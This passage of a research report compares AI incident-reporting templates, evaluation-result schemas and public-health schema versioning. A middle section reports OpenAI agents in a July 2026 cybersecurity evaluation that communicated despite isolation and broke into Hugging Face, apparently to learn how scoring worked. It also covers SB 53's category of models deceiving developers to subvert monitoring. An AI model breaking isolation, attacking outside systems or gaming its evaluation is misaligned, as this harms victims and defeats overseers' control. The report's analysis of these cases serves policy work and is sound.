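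The second form covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Commission published it in November 2025 as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). It follows the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists nine items:

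1. the start and end dates, or the best approximations
2. the harm and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement
6. the company's response
7. any action the company recommends to the authorities
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failure of safeguards
9. related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses

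The first seven belong in the initial report, and a company that lacks some of the information must record that it is missing. This rule is sensible because it distinguishes information the company doesn't have yet from a field left blank. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect the form to have a clear field for its status, because the Code requires initial, intermediate and final reports. The high-risk form has that field.

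Both forms are documents for a person to fill in. An official could retype the tick-box answers into a database, but would have to read the rest. The EU's reporting format for finance is more structured. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) cites a regulation that gives financial firms standard templates for reporting computer failures, with a data glossary and detailed instructions.

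### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential web portal, but does not list the portal's questions. The law requires little detail in a report, which must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

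California's records may be the easiest official ones for software to process, because a web portal can store each answer in its own field. Outsiders will not be able to check this, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a report on the incidents it receives (CalMatters, 2025). The public will see this summary but not the individual incident records, which are the equivalent of a line list in public health surveillance.

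New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied the definition to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The shared definition is useful because an event that counts as an incident in one state should also count in the other, even if their reporting forms differ.

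| Format | What it consists of | Events without realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Downloadable data | Included as near harms |
| AIAAIC Repository | Online spreadsheet | Included if public and potentially harmful |
| OECD criteria | List of fields with answer formats | Recorded as hazards |
| CSET components | List of topics | Included as near misses |
| EU form, high-risk systems | Document to fill in | Excluded |
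| EU form, general-purpose models | Document to fill in | Near misses only as context for a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Web portal | Some deceptive behaviour by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Uses California's definition | Some deceptive behaviour by a model |

### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident serve the same purpose as case definitions in public health. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard. AIID's definition of an incident covers both, since it includes "an alleged harm or near harm event".

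The AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance narrows this definition in places. A rights infringement must affect people on a large scale, and damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The guidance is broader on causation, so if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the system has indirectly caused the harm.

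The form can leave out many AI incidents. If the scan-reading system in that example is a medical device and the patient dies, the company reports the death under medical device law. Under the AI Act, it would report only an infringement of fundamental rights. The Act's reporting duty does not cover AI in cars and aircraft. A count of the forms would therefore miss deaths involving these systems, although each would be an AI incident by the OECD's definition.

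SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of a model, require death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

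### Should companies have to report near misses?

Dixon and Frase want mandatory reports to cover near misses as well as harm. The argument comes from older safety-critical industries, which collect near misses because they can reveal a dangerous condition before anyone gets hurt. If a safeguard fails and a user happens to notice in time, engineers can learn as much as if someone had been injured. Some harms also look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate, so a reporting threshold based on seriousness may exclude them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

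One argument against requiring companies to report near misses is the workload it would create. The Commission's draft guidance says that limiting the duty to serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action. Near misses are also hard to define. The Code of Practice describes a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Read literally, this might include every time a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon. A company with hundreds of millions of users could record thousands of these refusals a day, and each company would interpret the definition differently.

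Requiring developers to report every near miss individually looks unworkable under this definition, but that is a reason to narrow the requirement rather than drop it. California's deception category does this by naming one kind of behaviour that matters even when nobody is hurt. Regulators could also ask for periodic totals of near misses in which a safeguard failed. The Code lets companies supply aggregate data on near misses, but only in a report on a related serious incident, so a developer with many alarming near misses and no serious incident would have no report to include them in.

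A database can include near misses without distorting its incident counts if it labels them as near misses. CDC can record confirmed and probable cases of a disease separately, and the OECD's severity field can separate hazards from incidents in the same way. AIID's basic record has no such field, so readers have to work out from the description whether anyone was harmed.

### Where the templates disagree

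Two organisations that agreed on what counts as an incident could still record it differently. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's forms with the OECD and CSET frameworks and found disagreement on four basic subjects:

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence | (not compared) |
| System | Registration, serial and version numbers | Use, autonomy, interaction with other systems | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
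| Cause | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Detailed categories from the start |
| Impact | Number of users affected | Many groups, such as children and businesses | Adds whether the harm can be remedied and how often it occurs |

The Commission does not define the end of an incident. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in March, the company fixes it on 1 April, and a patient who followed the advice leaves hospital in May. The end date could be in April or in May, and a database that mixed the two would give meaningless figures for how long incidents last.

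The bigger flaw in the question about users is that it can miss the people harmed. One of the Commission's examples of a serious incident is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The user of that system is the employer, so a company could truthfully report one affected user even if thousands of applicants had lost the chance of a job.

The Commission initially asks for less information about causes than the OECD does, which suits a company that has only just discovered a problem. The OECD's list of options makes reports easier to compare, but choosing from it requires an early judgement about the cause. One option also combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", although a driver who trusts an automated car too much and a criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud call for different remedies.

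Sidhu and colleagues attribute much of this variation to disagreement about what a report is for. A report meant to explain an incident needs logs and technical documents, while one meant only to alert an authority that something needs investigating needs just a few fields. CDC reached a similar conclusion when it offered states a minimal file for emergencies in place of the full message.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that starts with a brief report and adds detail through follow-up reports. It defines the end date as the point when the system returned to normal functioning, and counts affected users and non-users separately. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, a purpose that symbols serve in CDC's tables. The researchers want reports to be exportable in machine-readable form, although they published the template as a printed form.

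A company can answer such questions only if it logged the relevant information, however detailed the form is. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety policies of 11 developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace what happens to a model's output once other people use it. The others may do more than they publish.

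### Entering the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

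An outsider who tried to enter these facts in three of the templates could fill in roughly the following:

| Subject | OECD criteria | Code of Practice items | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | First known occurrence: July 2026, exact day needed | Start and end: July 2026, as an approximation | Start: estimated. Detection and end: unknown |
| System | OpenAI agents, version blank. Interaction of multiple systems: yes | Model involved: blank | Model name and version: blank, though both are mandatory |
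| Harm | Type: probably economic or property. Severity: hazard or incident | Victim: Hugging Face. Harm: needs its account | Affected party: Hugging Face, a non-user. Economic damage: unknown |
| Cause | Direct cause | Chain of events: in outline. Root cause: blank | Model issue and deployment context, both suspected |

OpenAI and Hugging Face each have part of the missing information. OpenAI knows which models ran, what instructions they had and which safeguards failed, while Hugging Face knows how the break-in harmed it. Under the Code, the developer reports all of this, including the harm to the victim, so OpenAI would need Hugging Face's help to complete its report. The Commission's high-risk form would fit worst because it has fields for a serial number and EU registration, which agents in a test don't have.

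The break-in meets AIID's definition because it is at least a near harm. It also meets AIAAIC's, which covers public events that potentially cause harm. Under the OECD's definition, it is an incident if it damaged property or breached certain legal rights, and a hazard otherwise. The AI Act's definition would require serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. But the Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach among the events to report and gives cyberattacks as an example, so the break-in would very probably be reportable for a model that the Code covers.

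California is the hardest case. A break-in at a software platform would not normally injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, so only the category for deception could apply. Agents that communicate when they are supposed to be isolated have arguably subverted their developer's controls, but that is not the same as deceiving the developer. The agents were also being evaluated, but the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, and this one tested cybersecurity. The behaviour would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a model evading its developer's control in its definition of that risk, which supports reporting. A company's lawyers could argue either side, and the developer first decides whether to report.

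The number of incidents is just as uncertain. One evaluation led to an attack on one victim, which suggests a single incident. But OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents had run commands on its own research computers on 19 July. That could be part of the same incident or a second one with a different victim. If each agent that joined the attack counts as a separate incident, there were about 700. Under the Code, OpenAI could put several similar incidents into one report. The template by Sidhu and colleagues repeats its questions for every system that contributed. This is manageable if all the agents were copies of one model and count as one system, but counting each agent as a system would require about 700 sets of answers, which is impractical.

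Epidemiologists deal with this by counting both outbreaks and cases, and CDC publishes both figures for measles. An AI incident record could likewise have one ID for the event and a separate field for the number of agents involved. Neither the OECD's criteria nor the Code's list has such a field, so a report on one faulty agent and a report on 700 agents acting together could look much the same in a database.

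## What structured formats exist for reporting AI evaluation results?

A complete record should be much easier to produce for an evaluation than for an unplanned incident, because evaluators plan their tests and the software that runs them can log every setting. Yet developers and leaderboards often publish little more than the names of the model and the test and a score. Researchers have proposed several formats that add the missing context. One of them, Every Eval Ever, has a public database large enough to show how much context is usually missing.

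### Why two scores on the same test may not be comparable

An evaluation harness is software that runs tests on a model and records the scores. Harnesses differ in how they word prompts, collect answers and mark them. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the first score to HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and the second to the open-source LM Evaluation Harness. HELM checked which answer letter the model wrote, while the LM Evaluation Harness at the time compared how probable the model found the full text of each answer.

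The metric can also vary while keeping the same name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower number is better. An evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text to get a total loss, L, and then calculates e^(L/N). Some scripts set N to the number of words and others to the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Batzner and colleagues calculated both for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

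| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Each model's total loss is the same in both columns. Llama's number changes more because Llama splits the text into more tokens, about 1.28 per word by these figures, compared with 1.05 for OPT. Llama's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's if both are per token, and 28% lower if both are per word. Someone who mistakenly compared one model's per-token number with the other's per-word number could get a gap of 19% or 56%.

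An easier answer format can hide an improvement between models. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) noted in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%. OpenAI had used questions with one correct choice. SecureBio's recommended version requires a model to find every correct choice, and when SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

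The service that runs a model also affects its scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 HELM tests and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The local rerun produced answers that the harness could mark, and some were right. On another test, WikiFact, the scores agreed about 92% of the time. The differences were probably random variation, because the test used a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers vary more between runs.

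AI agents add another variable, the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. These are results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research:

| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The newer model is far ahead with one scaffold and behind with the other, so a table that omitted the scaffold could support either ranking.

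### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a schema from the EvalEval Coalition, whose members work at universities, non-profits and companies such as IBM and Hugging Face. About 150 researchers and practitioners gave feedback on it. Each record is a JSON document about one run of one model. It covers the source, the model, the configuration and the results, and it can link to a file of individual questions.

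Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, reproduce a real record of GPT-4o's results on a group of HELM tests. This is part of it:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | 0.2.2 | The edition of the schema |
| evaluation_id | helm_capabilities/openai_gpt-4o-2024-11-20/1777589796.73 | The group of tests, the model, and the time when someone created the record (30 April 2026, in seconds since 1970) |
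| source_type | documentation | The contributor took the result from a published source |
| source_organization_name | crfm | The Stanford centre that runs HELM |
| evaluator_relationship | third_party | Someone independent of OpenAI ran the test |
| eval_library | helm, version unknown | The harness |
| model_info.id | openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | The developer and the exact model |
| inference_platform | unknown | The service that ran the model |
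| evaluation_name | MMLU-Pro | The test, a harder successor to MMLU |
| lower_is_better | false | A higher score is better |
| min_score, max_score | 0.0, 1.0 | The range of possible scores |
| score | 0.713 | The model answered 71.3% of the questions correctly |

The source fields identify who published the result and who ran the test. Values for the evaluator_relationship field include "first_party", when the model's developer ran the test, and "self", when the contributor did. The field can be hard to apply to republished scores. For example, the website LLM Stats gathers scores from elsewhere, so it may be an independent source for a score that the developer produced. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists a proposal to base the field on who produced the score. One reviewer also asked why the field ignores the evaluator's relationship to the test's creators. That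 seems a fair question, because an organisation that promotes its own benchmark also has an interest in the results.

The model fields identify the model and either the online platform or the local software that ran it. The configuration fields cover settings such as temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and software should not assume a default for it. The MMLU-Pro result above omits these settings, so a reader could not rerun the test exactly.

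The results section has one entry for each score, with its range and a lower_is_better field. Software needs this field to interpret a score, since 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic output but poor on a coding test. But the schema has no field to mark an average. The GPT-4o record contains five test scores and their mean, 0.634, in the same form, so a program that counts entries would count six tests. One user told the coalition that their software had to guess which entries were averages.

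The optional file of individual questions is the equivalent of a line list. It can hold each prompt, answer and score and, for agents, every use of a tool. Each question has an ID and a hash, a short code that software calculates from the question and its reference answer. Batzner and colleagues needed the hash when they reran a HELM test on matching product listings. All 1,000 question IDs in their run matched the official ones, but none of the hashes did. A newer version of a common data-processing library had reordered the source data, so the harness selected 1,000 different questions and gave them the same IDs.

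Every Eval Ever requires contributors to fill in only seven top-level fields, and they can enter "unknown" for the harness. The requirements are low because stricter ones would have excluded most existing results. CDC made a similar choice with its mandatory data elements, but it also tells health departments which optional elements are critical. Every Eval Ever divides its fields only into required and optional, so temperature has no higher priority than a minor note. An intermediate level would show contributors which fields to look for first, without excluding older records.

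### Converters and the validator

Few contributors would fill in thousands of these records by hand, so the coalition provides converters, programs that turn a harness's output into the shared format. The main ones cover HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Volunteers have written converters for another 15 sources, mostly public leaderboards.

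A converter often has to interpret the data as well as rename fields. The LM Evaluation Harness records whether a higher score is better, so its converter inverts that value to fill in lower_is_better. HELM splits each run across several files, which the converter has to combine. Inspect logs may list the same model under different names, depending on which company served it, and the converter tries to give it a single name.

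A validator then checks that the required fields are present and that each value has the right type and, where the schema has a fixed list, comes from that list. Contributors can run it locally, and a bot can run it on submissions to the database. The validator flags likely duplicates but does not reject them. Both LLaMA results can stay in the database because their records list different harnesses.

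The validator cannot detect a false score that is correctly formatted. A maintainer reviews each submission, but Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole collection with mid-range or high-end models would cost roughly $220,000 to $370,000. Their estimate excludes the extra cost of testing agents.

### What the database covers, and what is missing

By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 source formats. The model count is probably too high, because the list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another for "Human". About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. The collection therefore mainly records what researchers and leaderboards publish.

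Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format fills in selected fields, then averaged across the 31 formats:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric ID | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Serving platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

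These averages give a small leaderboard as much weight as alphaXiv. If every row counts equally, the serving platform is missing or unknown in 98% of them. The average across formats is better for judging how reporting practices vary, while the 98% figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the data to compare scores.

A field may be blank even when the evaluator withheld nothing. For example, a paper may give the temperature in an appendix that the contributor didn't transcribe. Some fields also matter less for some models. Nobody outside the company knows the size of many commercial models, but the evaluator can always find out which service it used.

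### Evaluation Cards: the five levels and four signals

Evaluation Cards, another EvalEval project, is a website that helps people interpret these records. It combines them with information about models and descriptions of benchmarks. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from papers and online documentation. Policymakers can read a plain-language summary, and researchers can switch to a view with the detailed settings.

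The site places every score on a path with up to five levels. The example here is a GPT-5 score that a leaderboard might list only as "MATH":

| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
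| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path keeps software from confusing a score on the advanced questions with one on the whole benchmark. Software also has to recognise different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, their software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

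The site then calculates four signals:

| Signal | How the site calculates it |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result that lacks the temperature or the maximum answer length. Agent tests also need the harness, the plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | Averages how fully the available data fill 28 fields about a benchmark and its results |
| Provenance | Shows who reported a score, whether anyone else reported it, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
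| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

The reproducibility check is minimal. A result could pass with both settings filled in but no prompt, even though the prompt may affect the score more than either setting.

The site sets its comparability threshold at 5% of a test's score range, so on a test scored from 0 to 100, it flags gaps of more than five points. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. The site checks for gaps between different setups from one organisation and between results from different organisations.

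A single threshold is simple but crude. On a 30-question test, changing two answers can move the score by 6.7 points, which could easily happen by chance. The difference between 95% and 99% would not trigger a flag, although the lower-scoring model made five times as many errors. Perplexity has no upper limit, so applying the threshold to it requires setting an arbitrary maximum.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

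In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked a plan and limits. Developers' own reports left out the basic settings more often than independent reports did.

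The median completeness score looks just as bad, at 10.7%, but it seems to reflect mainly that most benchmarks don't have a description in the system yet. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the automatically drafted descriptions. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Many of the benchmarks without a description may have good documentation elsewhere.

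Independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of scores that several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the comparability threshold.

The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the data, so this result does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong or that any two reports have an even chance of conflicting. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the rate of disagreement was 7.2%. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and the site flagged only six for disagreement. Some of the disagreements may come from incorrect matching. In one flagged case, "Llama 3.2", Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes,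 so the two may have tested different models.

The audit is more convincing about missing settings than about disagreement between scores. Readers can check whether a record includes the temperature setting, but when settings are missing, they can't tell whether two scores differ because of an error, a different method or a different model.

### Formats for safety evaluations and system cards

Readers of a safety evaluation need information that a general schema may not cover. If a model scores poorly on questions about biological weapons, for example, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

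| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would suggest a dangerous capability or rule it out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation (how evaluators drew out the model's abilities) | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
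| Baseline | 5 | How human experts performed |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would disprove the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. If developers have good reasons to keep details of these tests secret, STREAM allows them to give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

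Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. All three reports left out an example question and full elicitation details. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two did the reverse. The reports predate STREAM and describe models from spring 2025, so they are a baseline for later system cards and not a guide to current ones.

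STREAM consists of a checklist and a three-page template. Developers could meet all its requirements in prose, so a program comparing two reports would still have to extract and match their answers. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more compact document, separate from Evaluation Cards, that lists a model's benchmarks, metrics, prompting methods, languages and safety results. When the researchers tried to fill it in for Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric or prompting method for any of them. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score averaged over six datasets, which could conceal a poor result on one of them.

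Inspect automatically writes a log for every test. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log includes the model, the task, the settings, the overall results, and the input, output and score for each question. The format has its own version number, currently 2. Inspect also saves a log when a test fails, and a status field shows whether the run finished. If someone later changes the tags or metadata, the log can record the edit and its origin. The default file is compressed, but the commands described in UK AISI's *inspect log* can print any log as JSON and can also print the schema.

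A developer could meet many of STREAM's criteria using an Inspect log, but would still need to explain why the test matters and what they concluded from it. Publishing the full log would also reveal the questions. Developers might then train future models on them, and some questions about weapons could be dangerous to release. A practical compromise would be to publish the settings and overall scores in a shared format and give the full log to an independent evaluator.

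Governments have so far advised on what evaluation reports should contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) with contributions from several countries' AI institutes, recommends stating a test's purpose, methods, model configuration and uncertainty, but does not define a data format.

### Do leading developers publish in a shared format?

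No leading developer appears to publish its evaluation results routinely in a shared, machine-readable format. In May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed as a source organisation in Every Eval Ever. Google DeepMind was the source of 108 results (about 0.05% of the total) and ByteDance's Seed team of 261, but volunteers may have copied even these from public pages.

Developers' scores do reach the database by other routes. Evaluation Cards had 213 results for GPT-5, and 27 of them were OpenAI's own. But when other people transcribe a score, they can include only the settings the developer published, and they can make mistakes.

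The EvalEval Coalition is trying to persuade companies to submit results directly. In August 2026, its *How to use Evaluation Cards* offered a verified mark for results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. The mark should help readers confirm where a score came from, although it wouldn't show that the score is correct. Developers can also convert their records to a format that Hugging Face displays on the model's page, with a link to the full record.

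The technical work looks modest. A company that uses Inspect could run the existing converter, while one with a private harness would have to write its own converter. Since the schema accepts partial records, a company could start by submitting the scores it already publishes in its system cards, along with the temperature, the answer limit and the harness.

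## Can a schema change without breaking comparison over time?

Public health agencies and AI researchers both have to revise their schemas as diseases, tests and AI systems change. What they revise determines whether old records remain comparable with new ones. CDC can add a field for a patient's medication without affecting the comparison of case counts from year to year, but if it changes the case definition, the count means something different, even if every field keeps its name.

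A version number solves most problems caused by changes to how a schema arranges its fields and codes, such as adding a field. A new case definition changes what the data mean. A version number can then show where the trend breaks, but repairing the trend takes more data.

### Changing the container

A container change is additive if old records stay valid and existing software keeps working. Otherwise it is breaking. Some changes are safe for old records but not for old software, or the other way round:

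| Change | Do old records fit the new schema? | Can old software read new records? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional field | Yes | Yes, if it ignores fields it doesn't recognise |
| Make a field required | Not if they lack it | Yes |
| Rename a field | Not if the name identifies the field | Not if it looks for the old name |
| Add a code to a list | Yes | Only if it can handle an unfamiliar code |
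| Retire a code | Not if they use it | Yes |

CDC made several of these changes at once when it updated its message mapping guides for sexually transmitted diseases (STDs) and congenital syphilis. Health departments were at different stages of adopting the guides, so CDC supported two versions of each:

| | STD guide | Congenital syphilis guide |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, still supported | 1.0.2 | 1.0.1 |
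| Preferred version | 1.1.0 | 1.1.0 |
| Fields added in 1.1.0 | 14, mostly on medications and complications | 7, on laboratory results and links to the mother's case |
| Fields renamed in 1.1.0 | 2 | 2 |

CDC preferred new adopters to start with 1.1.0. It asked departments already working on an earlier version, such as STD 1.0, to make the small upgrade to 1.0.2 and then assess when their systems could move to 1.1.0. It added new codes to both the older and the preferred versions, so a department could use current codes without rebuilding its messages. The drawback is that CDC has to maintain and check both versions.

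The renamed fields probably caused little trouble. Georgia Tech's *Case Based Surveillance Implementation Guide* explains that data elements in these guides are distinguished mainly by their identifiers, which are typically standard codes. Software that reads the code can ignore a new label. The programs that failed when Johns Hopkins renamed a column in its COVID-19 files could identify the column only by its label.

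Moving to a different format is harder. CDC provides crosswalk files for departments leaving the older NETSS format. These files match NETSS data elements to those in the HL7 guides, but some elements have no direct equivalent. CDC also retires codes. In 2026 it stopped accepting notifications of "dengue-like illness", and its system now returns an error for any new case with that code. The error is inconvenient but better than silently accepting records that CDC no longer counts.

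Every Eval Ever, the shared schema for AI evaluation results, has similar rules. According to Batzner and colleagues, its maintainers approve additive fields as they come up, while breaking changes go through three stages. Someone proposes the change and explains the problem it would solve, the community reviews it, and the maintainers accept, modify, defer or decline it. If the maintainers can't agree, the majority decides and the change log records the dissent. Old records remain valid under the version they were submitted with, and the maintainers don't rewrite them when a new version appears.

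Even adding a top-level field can break validation, because the schema rejects any that it doesn't define. A validator built for version 0.2.2 would reject a later record that contained a new one. Software therefore has to read the version number first and then choose the matching rules.

The process has not yet been shown to work for a large revision. The EvalEval Coalition's review in July 2026 listed 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 and no resolved ones, and a proposed tool for upgrading old records was still awaiting approval. One reviewer wanted a mandatory field for whether a model ran locally or through an online service. This information is useful, but most existing records don't include it, and the maintainers couldn't reliably add it afterwards.

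### Changing what counts as a case

CSTE, the epidemiologists' professional body, approves changes to American case definitions on a yearly cycle, and CDC puts them into effect. *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (McIntyre, 2026), a letter to state epidemiologists, lists revised definitions for four notifiable conditions. One is campylobacteriosis, a bacterial infection of the gut. Laboratory evidence alone is now enough for a case, which should raise the count, but health departments must wait 90 days, up from 30, before counting the same person again, which should lower it.

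The code for campylobacteriosis is still 11020. A program that selects records by code alone would combine cases counted under two different definitions into one series. To separate them, it also needs the year or, better, a field that gives the version of the definition.

Lyme disease shows how large the effect can be. Before 2022, health departments needed clinical information to classify most cases, and those with thousands of positive tests struggled to collect it. The 2022 definition let areas with high rates of the disease report cases from laboratory evidence alone. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, compared the first year under the new rule with the average for 2017–2019:

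| Area | Average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| All high-incidence areas | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
| All low-incidence areas | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |

The researchers concluded that the increase probably reflected the new methods rather than a greater risk of infection, and that it prevented detailed comparison with earlier data.

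CDC had tried to predict the effect. *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance* (Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues, 2022) used 2012–2018 records from 10 high-incidence states to estimate the counts that a rule close to the new one would have produced. It predicted that counts would rise by 20% on average, with changes in individual states and years ranging from a 40% fall to an 80% rise.

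The actual increase in Lyme disease counts in high-incidence areas was 73%, but Massachusetts and New York accounted for more than two-thirds of it. Both had already changed how they tracked the disease to reduce the workload, so their old counts did not reflect the old national definition. Without those two states, the increase was 26%, fairly close to the retrospective estimate. The comparison is rough because the years and averaging methods differ, but it suggests that a retrospective estimate can work reasonably well where people applied the old definition consistently, and badly where they had stopped.

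The new rule also left the symptom onset date field mostly empty, although the schema did not change. Health departments recorded this date for 68% of cases in 2017–2019 but only 5% in 2022, because they no longer had to contact doctors for clinical details. Test and report dates were still available, but cases counted by those dates peaked two weeks later than cases counted by onset date. A program that put all these dates in one column would make the Lyme season appear to shift.

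Anyone who reuses the data has to deal with the break too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes Lyme disease rates as an indicator of climate change. According to EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024), the agency revised all of its Lyme figures to account for the new definition.

### Counting the same events twice

Statisticians can repair a trend more reliably if they classify the same events under both definitions. They did this for causes of death when the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. CDC's *Comparability ratio* (2026) explains the calculation:

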